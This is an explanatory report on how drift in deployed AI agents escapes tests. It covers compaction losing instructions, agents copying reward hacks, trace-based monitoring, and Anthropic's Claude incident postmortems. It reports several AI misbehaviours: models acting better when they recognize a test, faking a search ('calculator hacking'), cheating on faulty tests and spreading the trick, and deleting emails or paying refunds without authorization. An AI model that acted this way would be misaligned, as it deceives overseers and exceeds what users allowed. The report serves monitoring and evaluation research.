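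Models' awareness of being tested has already distorted results, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In 2025, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. After researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, the rate was roughly 8%.

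A benchmark could still detect drift if the gap between test and real behaviour stayed constant, because the score would fall when the agent got worse. The score becomes misleading when an update changes the gap. If a new version recognizes tests more often and follows the rules more carefully when it does, the score improves while customers see the same behaviour as before, or worse. The evidence so far that agents behave differently when they recognize a test mostly concerns tests of good conduct. The refund shop therefore has more reason to doubt a perfect score for following policy under pressure than one for adding up prices.

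### Tests built from real use

Tests made from real conversations should be harder for a model to recognize as tests and closer to what customers ask. Williams and colleagues take conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model's behaviour in use. After release, the same grading model checks real traffic, so anyone with access to that traffic can measure how accurate the forecast was. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

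When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's older approach used real prompts that had caused trouble before. On the categories that both approaches cover, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older one 54%, which is close to chance. Evaluation awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real traffic on every measure.

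The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

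Agents make this harder, because a run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change outside data. The new model cannot act on live systems in a test, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had no extra information, a model asked to pick out the real run mistook the simulated one for it only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

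*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from failures instead of ordinary traffic. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour in plain words, for example "claims that the tests passed without running them". Programs search stored traces for likely examples, and a cheap language model confirms which ones show the behaviour. The system then cuts each confirmed trace just before the bad decision and gives everything up to that point to another model, which writes the next turn. Three model judges score that turn from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 4 is a pass.

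Min and colleagues applied this to 252,557 sessions from two harnesses, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for general tasks. It produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 test cases. Nine leading models passed 26.7% of the time on average, from 22.9% for the weakest to 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The results differed widely by what the situation required:

| What the next turn had to do | Mean pass rate |
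|---|---|
| Make a well-formed tool call | 67.9% |
| Respond properly to an error, feedback or a user's constraint | 33.5% |
| Make only claims that the evidence supports | 28.9% |
| Carry out a required check before going on | 8.1% |

The low scores do not mean that agents fail three times out of four in use, because every test case comes from a moment when some agent had already gone wrong. The judges also see only a single turn, so a model that would have corrected itself one step later still fails. The standard is high as well, and 57.0% of the failed replies avoided the unwanted behaviour but did not satisfy the full scoring rules. The measurements are reasonably sound. Two human reviewers both confirmed the behaviour in 84 of 100 sampled cases, and on those the judges' verdicts agreed with the humans' 81.0% of the time.

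OpenAI's older collection of troublesome prompts was also selected for past failures, and it predicted real trends poorly. TraceDance is probably also poor at forecasting how often a behaviour will occur, though nobody seems to have tested this. It is better suited to checking whether a known fault has come back. OpenAI has some evidence for this kind of use. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, it built tests from the observed failures, and improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

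For the refund shop, a fresh sample of last week's conversations would include the lost parcels, which the old benchmark does not. But Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. The sample also couldn't test how the agent uses new tools, because those conversations contain no occasion to use them. The shop would also depend on a grader to judge which refunds were right.

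## Changes within one long run and between agents

An agent may behave differently at the end of a run than at the start, even if its model, system prompt and tools stay fixed. Tests built from real conversations still don't account for this. A model's behaviour depends on everything in its context, the text it can read at one time. During a long run, the context fills up and the harness summarizes older text to make room. An agent with a memory also reads a growing number of notes from earlier runs, and an agent in a team reads what its teammates have written.

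These changes cause drift when they become more common. For example, if the refund agent's sessions get longer, the harness cuts text in more of them, and average quality may fall even though nobody has edited anything.

### How an instruction disappears

Engineers call this shortening of older text compaction. Suppose a shop employee gives the refund agent a backlog of 300 requests and begins with the instruction "Don't pay any refund above $100 until I approve it."

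1. The instruction sits near the top of the context. When the agent reaches a $140 refund, it stops and asks.
2. Order records, policy checks and messages pile up until the context is nearly full. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual trigger at 90–95% of the available space.
3. The harness asks a model, usually the agent's own, to summarize the work so far. The summary lists the finished requests, the open ones and the next step, but omits the approval rule.
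4. The harness deletes the history and starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
5. Another $140 refund comes up. Nothing in the context forbids it, so the agent pays.

The model writes its next summary from the first one, so the rule cannot return unless somebody repeats it. *KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. Let $H_1$ be a history with the rule, $H_2$ one without it, and $C$ the compaction. If the summary omits the rule, $C(H_1)$ can equal $C(H_2)$ even though $H_1\neq H_2$, and the model then cannot use the summary to distinguish the two histories.

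Salle and colleagues suspect that models summarize what they need to continue the task, and so leave out rules about how to work, which they need only to do the task correctly. Even when explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist, the models dropped many of them. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that summaries also tend to overemphasize passages that the history repeats. A summary may therefore favor the agent's hundreds of order lookups over the rule, which the employee stated only once.

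### How often rules get lost

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect with nine rules. Five were company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, and four were safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. In each session the agent received a rule, did some harmless work, and then got a request it could fulfil only by breaking that rule. A program rather than a model judge checked the resulting tool call.

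The experiment covered seven models and 1,323 sessions. With the whole history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke a rule in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. In a separate test with repeated compaction, the rate rose to 78% over four rounds. The violation rate increased by 50 percentage points for company rules and 6 for safety norms.

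Chen also has good evidence that the missing text was the cause. GLM-5.1 followed the rules in a long, uncompacted history. It broke them in 60% of sessions when Chen removed the rule from the summary, and in none when Chen put it back. GLM-5.1 broke the company rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries, but in 53% with DeepSeek's. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for writing summaries could therefore change the agent's behavior without changing the agent's own model.

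The increase in violations also depended on where the rule was. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user and by 45 when it came from memory, but did not rise when it was in the system message, which the harness preserved. The employee's instruction is therefore probably at greater risk than the refund policy in the shop's system prompt, which is probably safe.

The 30% figure is not a forecast for real use, because every session ended with a forbidden request and Chen kept the summaries very short. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

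Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, used much longer histories. In their first experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the history into a summary once it exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a scripted message then told the agent to go on. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13. Restoring the instruction may not be enough if the summary has also changed the task. One summary turned the request for suggestions into an order to delete.

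The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries, and its loss led to a deletion in 37% of those cases. In Chen's experiments, agents broke a dropped rule 38% of the time. The close match is probably a coincidence, but in both sets of results agents often behaved acceptably without the rule, which makes its loss hard to notice.

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long histories and found that only 17% survived summarization on average. That figure is probably too pessimistic for leading products, because many of the histories were stitched together from separate conversations and most of the summarizing models were small or open. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real programming sessions from Claude Code and found that 81% of the users' constraints survived the next compaction. Compaction lost descriptions of what to build only 6% of the time, but it lost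 instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about 36% of the time.

Benchmark scores may hardly reflect any of this. Salle and colleagues made agents compact their context at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, on three long benchmarks. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not measurably change, because the agents could reread their own files to find out where they were. The rules against cheating were only in the context, and compaction often removed them. But the researchers found no sign that losing the rules caused cheating, because the cheating they saw had begun before the first compaction.

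Compaction does more harm on other tasks. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) used tasks that an agent had solved without compaction, and with the best summarizing model the agent solved 68.5% of them again. Some of that loss would occur in any rerun, even without compaction, because the tasks were chosen for having been solved once. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), however, compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one set of data-analysis tasks by 6.4 points, though it led some weaker agents into repetitive loops.

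### Does drift within a run keep growing?

One might expect an agent to stray further from its goal with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found instead that the distance levels off. At each turn $t$ they compared a test model's probabilities for the next words, $q_t$, with those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, for the same conversation:

$$D_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)=\sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

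The distance between the two models is zero when they agree completely. When three open models played the customer in τ-bench conversations, the distance stayed within a narrow band over about ten turns. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average distance by 6% to 12%.

Dongre and colleagues also gave models a rewriting task with increasingly contradictory instructions and fitted the equation

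$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall, and the expected change is zero at $D^*=-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, $a=29.2$ and $b=-1.43$, so $D^*\approx20.4$. The researchers interpret this as a force that pulls the model back. But values that vary independently around a fixed average would also give a slope $b$ of about −1, and the estimates without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. The data show no growth over a few turns, but they don't establish a restoring force.

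The experiment also did not test compaction, because the whole conversation stayed in the model's context. A constant distance from GPT-4.1 does not guarantee constant quality, since a model's mistakes can get worse while the distance stays the same. Chen's experiments and those of Wang and colleagues show what happens after text disappears from the context, but little about long conversations in which all of it remains.

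So the findings are compatible. A ten-turn refund conversation gives little reason to expect a steady decline, whereas a session with many compactions can lose rules in steps. Those losses eventually level off because few rules remain. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, an average of 0.92 of the three rules against cheating were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

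### When agents copy one another

A teammate's work can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent has lost nothing from its context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade tricks such as code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report that the task was impossible.

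Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in a team could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, in which code that had passed the tests was marked "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid changed the label to find out why. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the reviewed code cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, so rejecting it removes the permission but leaves working code for them to copy.

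Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on new problems in the same conversation. With an empty file, 70% of them cheated again, while 32% of agents that had not seen an accepted cheat did so. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so these notes passed on little of the tendency to cheat.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

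Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of these experiments, but agents at Google DeepMind found one themselves. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes 100 agents that worked on 71 open problems in mathematics and shared every accepted solution in a library. One agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the grading software, and the trick spread through the library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, that agent also saved the trick in its own memory for future runs. Within 85 minutes of the start, the group had "solved" all the remaining problems. A similar trick could spread among a shop's refund agents through a shared log of approved cases if one agent got a late return approved by entering it as defective.

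### Monitors that follow a run

A monitor that checks every step can intervene before a run ends. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), presents LivePlan, which checks a coding agent's steps against fixed rules. When the agent submits code without testing it, for example, or repeats an action without making progress, LivePlan gives it standard advice or a suggestion from another model. This raised the share of software issues solved by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

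An alarm from LivePlan is weak evidence that a run will fail, though. With the model MiniMax-M2.5, the monitor triggered advice in 83% of runs on a benchmark where the unaided agent solved 52.5% of the issues, so many alarms must have occurred in runs that would have succeeded without advice. The unnecessary advice did little harm, but a shop could not accept so many alarms if each one delayed a refund.

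He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compare the whole run so far with the task the user authorized. A language model sorts each step into fixed categories, from which a program calculates how far the agent has departed from its role, its goal and the available evidence. The program combines the three into one deviation, $u_t$, and keeps a running total,

$$s_t=\gamma s_{t-1}+u_t,$$

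where $\gamma$ determines how much earlier steps count. Several small deviations can thus add up to an alarm. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the best of nine measures that looked at single steps scored 73%. The three deviations scored 97% to 99% on finished runs.

With the two larger of the three language models tested, the monitor's F1 score during runs was above 93% in all three areas. F1 combines the share of drifting runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct. With these models, the monitor also flagged at most 4.2% of normal runs. If the same rate held at the refund shop, 1,000 ordinary requests a day would produce up to 42 false alarms. This estimate is rough because the test included only 80 normal runs. The researchers also constructed the drifting runs.

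The monitor did much worse with agents that only appeared to make progress, for example by rechecking evidence without settling anything. Its median F1 score for these runs was 18.2%. It did well mainly on desktop tasks, where the screen showed whether the task was finished.

Early warnings are also difficult. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a monitoring model scored 68% on the 50-to-100 scale after seeing half of a web-search run and 81% after seeing all of it. Monitors can also become less reliable when conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor for simulated robots. The monitor's false alarm rate on successful runs was 8% to 9%, near the 10% target, but rose to 19–37% under compound drift, when failures became frequent. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes measuring how much each message reduces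 uncertainty about the next one, but does not test the method's false alarm rate or detection delay.

Lost instructions can be detected with less effort by storing the rules outside the context and checking after each compaction that they are still present. Chen did this and put the rules back each time, which reduced violations to zero in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues had a small model list the instructions in the user's messages, and the list kept over 90% of the instructions.

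### What a short test could have exposed

An ordinary short test never triggers compaction, so it cannot show what compaction deletes. But a tester can force compaction early, as Chen did, and then make a request that a rule forbids. The test must also score whether the agent followed that rule, because the task-completion score may stay the same even if the agent broke it. One forced compaction would have exposed the basic fault, but not how the losses build up over later rounds.

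Testing one agent with the team's exact instructions would have revealed some of the cheating. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A normal single-agent test would have missed the copying, but a tester could expose it by giving one agent a file containing an accepted cheat, as Vaid did in several experiments.

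In these cases, the contents of the test matter more than its length or the number of agents. But testers can only include a problem they already suspect, and nobody could have planted the DeepMind trick before an agent found it. Testers also need a group of agents to study how such a trick spreads, and the actual notes to study the effect of months of stored notes.

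## What reading traces shows and misses

A trace records what the agent did with a real customer, the live tools and the notes it had stored by then, so it can capture problems nobody thought to test for. Someone still has to recognize a problem in the trace and then work out whether it is new.

### The record of a refund

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a trace into spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call, and stores its start and end times along with a set of named fields. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span named "invoke_agent" covers one call to the agent. Model calls have the label "chat", as OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out, and tool calls have the label "execute_tool". For the leaking water bottle, the trace might look like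 this (with invented timings):

| Operation | Input | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat | The customer's complaint | A request to look up the order | 1.8 s |
| execute_tool | Order number | Delivered, credit card, $54.04 | 0.1 s |
| chat | The order record | A question asking the customer to confirm | 1.5 s |
| chat | The customer's confirmation | A request to start the return | 1.6 s |
| execute_tool | Order number, item number, payment method | "Return requested" | 0.2 s |
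| chat | The tool's result | The closing message | 1.2 s |

Two of the many other fields that a span can hold under OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* are especially useful for finding drift. One records the name of the model that the harness requested, and the other records the name of the model that answered ("gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" in the standard's examples). If the supplier points a general model name at a new version, the second field should change at once. It would probably stay the same if the supplier changed only the serving software. Another field records the agent's version, but it helps only if the shop updates that field every time it edits the prompt.

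A trace can contain less than engineers expect. OpenTelemetry makes it optional to record the messages, the system prompt and any retrieved documents, which may include personal data. With the default settings, the shop might know that the first model call took 1.8 seconds and how many tokens it used, but not what the customer wrote.

The standard is also still in development. Its maintainers have already renamed the field that counts prompt tokens, so a chart that uses the old name could drop to zero after a software update even though the agent is working as before.

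### What engineers do with traces

In *Agent System Operations*, Wang and colleagues compare 17 tools for collecting traces, including LangChain's LangSmith and the open-source Langfuse. In LangSmith, according to LangChain's *Observability concepts*, a "run" is a single step, a "trace" covers one user message and everything the agent does in response, and a "thread" is the whole session. The refund above would be one thread containing two traces.

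If a customer complains that a refund was too small, an engineer can read the conversation's messages and tool results in order and find that the order tool returned a price without tax. LangSmith also lets the engineer filter, compare and export other traces, such as all those from the same agent version, and attach scores to individual steps. Langfuse uses traces as input for dashboards, model judges and the datasets on which engineers test new prompts.

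Traces are also a good way to find a lost instruction. If the agent paid a $140 refund without approval, and the shop recorded the messages, an engineer can check in a minute whether the $100 rule was still in the input to the model call that requested the payment.

A full trace often contains enough evidence to catch a fault in a single run. Wang and colleagues tested this with 32 small tasks, each run three times. In one task, an agent read a refund policy and two order records, then had to update the right order. In 72 of the 96 runs, they altered one decision so that the agent chose the wrong order, skipped the policy check or relied on outdated data. A monitor that followed the whole run flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones.

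The result is encouraging, but the researchers planted the faults and included only 24 clean runs. A monitor that wrongly flags one clean run in ten would have an 8% chance of flagging none of them.

### Why one trace cannot show drift

Traces are good for diagnosis. The argument against using them to detect drift is that a trace describes one run, whereas drift is a difference between the runs before a change and the runs after it. Both groups normally include successes and failures, so no single trace can show that the failure rate has changed.

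Suppose the refund agent's failure rate rises from 2% to 4%. A failed run is twice as likely after the rise as before it, so finding one doubles the odds that the rise has happened. An engineer who thought there was a 10% chance of a rise should now put it at about 18%. A successful run is about 0.98 times as likely after the rise as before it (0.96/0.98), so finding one is almost no evidence either way.

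A single trace can sometimes prove that part of the agent has changed. If the trace shows a new model name, the engineer knows that the supplier has switched models. But the engineer still has to compare many runs to find out whether the new model is better or worse.

Reading more traces helps, though slowly. Suppose the engineer reads 50 randomly chosen traces a week, recognizes every failure, and raises an alarm at three or more. If the failure rate is $f$ and runs fail independently, the chance of an alarm is

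$$P(X\ge 3)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{50}{k}f^k(1-f)^{50-k}.$$

At a failure rate of 4%, this is about 32%. At the old rate of 2%, it is about 8%. So in any given week the engineer will probably miss a doubling of failures, and in a year with no drift at all there will be about four false alarms. A different threshold only trades one kind of error for the other:

| Traces read | Failures needed for an alarm | False alarm rate (failures still at 2%) | Chance of catching the rise to 4% |
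|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 26% | 60% |
| 50 | 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 50 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 400 | 13 | 6% | 81% |

Reading 400 traces at three minutes each would take 20 hours, but 50 are enough to detect a sharp rise in failures. If the failure rate jumped to 20%, a sample of 50 would reach the alarm threshold of three failures 99.9% of the time.

The calculation depends on a random sample. An engineer who opens only the traces behind customer complaints will find many failures in any week, but the failure rate in those traces can't be used to estimate the rate across all requests.

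### Failures that look correct at every step

It also depends on the engineer recognizing every failure, and engineers will probably miss some. Software that checks only whether each step finished without an error will not catch certain failures. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reimburses expenses. It reads a receipt, classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, checks the policy and pays. Every step finishes without an error, but a person who read the receipt would probably object.

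A person reading a trace can miss other failures too. Pandey describes a system that had to work out from partial details which client a request was about. It picked a near-duplicate of the right client, with high confidence. The next step fetched the wrong client's profile, and the one after that applied the risk rules to it. Each step was correct given its input and passed its own check. The later steps made the result look better supported by adding evidence that agreed with the mistake.

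The refund shop could have this problem with a father and son who share a name and an address. If the son requests a refund and the lookup tool returns only its best match, the father's account, the trace would contain that account and a refund that fits it. Nothing in the trace would show that the son exists.

Stale data can be as hard to notice. In the case described earlier, when a profile service timed out and the system fell back on cached or default values, Pandey explains that the system was designed to put availability ahead of accuracy. In the shop, the order tool might return last night's copy of an order that a human colleague refunded this morning. The agent checks the record, finds no earlier refund and refunds it again. The trace shows that the agent looked up the order, followed the policy and had a valid record to support its decision. To find the error, a reader would have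 to compare that record with the live database or wonder why the lookup took so long.

These cases are consistent with the perfect detection rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, the agent had read both order records and the monitor also received snapshots of the system's state, so the monitor had evidence to check the agent's choice against. In the father and son case, the contradicting fact may not appear in the trace at all, and then reading it more carefully would not help.

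Failures that look correct weaken the weekly sample further. If half of all failures look correct, the engineer sees the failure rate rise from 1% to 2% instead of from 2% to 4%, and the alarm at three failures catches the rise only 8% of the time. Traces may also reveal less over time about why an agent acted. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) links better base models to stronger reasoning without written steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let monitors catch them.

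### Scoring traces as they arrive

Liu (2026) writes in *ADE-PRF* that tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse record what an agent did but cannot show whether it is still reliable. Engineers would then have to read logs one by one to notice a decline, which is unworkable with tens of thousands of interactions a day.

Detecting drift depends on traces, because an operator can only observe a population of runs through its records. Software can score those traces in bulk. LangChain explains that in LangSmith an engineer sets up a rule with a filter, a sampling rate and an action. Such a rule might send 70% of the matching traces to an automatic test for vague answers. Liu, who works for a software company, wrongly describes a gap in these tools and proposes a framework to fill it.

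Google's cloud service has a feature built for this purpose. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* defines "quality drift" as an observable decrease in an agent's performance over time, and describes a loop that typically runs every ten minutes:

1. The monitor draws a sample of live traces that match the operator's filters.
2. An evaluation service scores them on the metrics the operator has chosen, such as safety.
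3. The monitor stores the results and sends the numerical scores to a dashboard, which charts them over time.

The engineer can also open any scored trace and read the reasons for its score. This works only if the traces include the messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions, so an operator who has left message recording off has to turn it on first.

The monitor can take much longer than its ten-minute interval to detect a decline. A shop with 1,000 requests a day gets about seven in ten minutes, and with a 10% sample the monitor scores fewer than one of them on average. Collecting the 400 traces from the calculation above takes four days. If the shop pays to score every trace, it takes just under ten hours, assuming the scores are correct.

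Google Cloud also lets operators cap the number of traces scored in each round to limit costs. With a low cap, the monitor scores a smaller share of traffic in busy periods, so a fault that appears only under heavy load will affect the average less than it should.

Pandey's cases support the objection to some extent. The engineers found the mistaken client matches after several days, when the mix of later decisions showed unusual spikes. They found the stale data by comparing the times when the tool was slow with the times when decisions shifted. Both discoveries came from comparing many runs, and neither required anyone to recognize a bad run. An outside audit of Claude Code session logs also relied on comparing many runs.

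Traces can therefore reveal drift, but not when read one at a time, and this limit still affects many teams. LangChain's *LLM observability & monitoring* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of teams had set up tools to observe their agents, but only 37% evaluated live traffic. LangChain sells such tools, so the figures for all teams may be lower if many respondents were its customers.

Continuous scoring shares some of this limitation. Scoring more traces reduces random error but cannot add facts the traces lack. A model judge that reads last night's copy of the order has no more evidence of a mistake than the engineer had, even after 10,000 traces. If the shop's double payments all come from stale records, the quality score could stay level while the losses grow. To detect them, the shop would have to count refunds per order in its payment system or track how often the order tool responds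 slowly. Model judges also make errors even when the trace contains the evidence.

Comparing two periods requires traces from both. According to LangChain, LangSmith's hosted service deletes traces after 180 days unless someone has added them to a dataset. A shop that wants to compare this December with last December has to save a sample by June.

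## Declines in deployed systems that tests did not show

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of declines that reached customers and that the usual tests did not detect. Three episodes between April 2025 and April 2026 are unusually well documented, but they can't show how often tests fail, because companies have little reason to publicize faults that their tests caught, and declines that nobody noticed go unreported. The companies also chose what to disclose, and outside evidence about Claude Code and GPT-4o doesn't entirely match their accounts.

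### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts, where the answers were worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests for the model. Two more faults followed on the Google chips. On August 25, a wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer. A day later, new code for choosing the next word triggered a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

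Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic says it was hard to distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, its engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic had withdrawn a faulty rollout from another model, Opus 4.1, on August 28, according to a status notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Apparently the same fault continued to corrupt Sonnet 4's output until September 2.

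In a later notice, which Willison (2025) also quotes, Anthropic said that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About a week later, it reported in its postmortem that roughly 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. Both statements can be true, because a coding agent sends a new request at every step. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently of each other, a session with 100 requests has a 55% chance of containing at least one. In practice, a session that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so the fault affected fewer sessions than this calculation implies, but misrouted more requests in each.

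Anthropic normally tests changes on benchmarks, has engineers try them by hand, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent may write a garbled line, see the program fail, rewrite the line and still pass the test. The score won't reflect the extra work. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

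A repair exposed the compiler bug. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates for each next word across many chips. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word was sometimes missing from the list at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they took to be the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates when the chips handled certain numbers of requests together. Whether the error appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the method, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

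Anthropic rolled back the two faulty changes between September 2 and 12, began correcting the routing on September 4, and switched to an exact method for finding candidates.

A benchmark that checked answers for characters that don't belong there could easily have caught the corrupted text, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its release process. For the compiler bug, engineers could have compared the chips' candidates with those from an ordinary processor, which computed them correctly, but the results would have differed only in tests with an affected number of requests. The routing error would have been harder to catch, because the test requests would have had to take the same route as customers' requests. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average in early August would have fallen by less than one point. Anthropic has promised to run evaluations continuously on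 its production systems to catch errors of this kind.

A larger sample of traces would have helped less. Among 400 random requests in early August, about three would have gone to the wrong server, and a reader can't tell from a mediocre answer that the request was misrouted. Live monitoring had the best chance of catching the problem, provided it recorded which server handled each request. Anthropic could then have compared servers on the same day, without needing a baseline from July. It could also have counted the short prompts sent to servers meant for long prompts.

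### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next episode concerned the harness. Anthropic traced it to the three Claude Code changes mentioned earlier, which affected different users at different times:

| Change | In effect | What tests had shown before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
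| Earlier reasoning lost in sessions that had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | No fault |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | No decline in several weeks |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Much of the detection still came from user complaints, and Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples. Complaints are a weaker source of information when nobody is watching the agent. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) said that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality goes unnoticed until several tasks later.

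Anthropic's internal tests had measured a small loss from the change in effort setting, so InfoQ is wrong to include it when it writes that the tests caught none of the three problems. Anthropic had judged the loss acceptable in exchange for shorter waits, but users disagreed. More testing would not have settled that disagreement, and a simple live measure might have misled the company further. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium, so anyone counting how many switched back would have concluded that users were content.

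Claude lost its earlier reasoning because of a change meant to save users money. Anthropic temporarily keeps a processed copy of a session's prompt so that the next turn costs less. After an hour without activity, the copy expires and the servers must process the whole history again. Engineers meant to shorten that history by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned, but the system deleted it repeatedly and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn. The repeated deletions also made the stored copies unusable, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

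This code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by employees. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Idle sessions are routine for some people, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 open and estimated that he prompted more in such sessions than in new ones.

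The length limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not give the number of evaluations or tasks. A drop this small may be partly due to chance if it was the worst of many results, although its appearance in both models makes that less likely.

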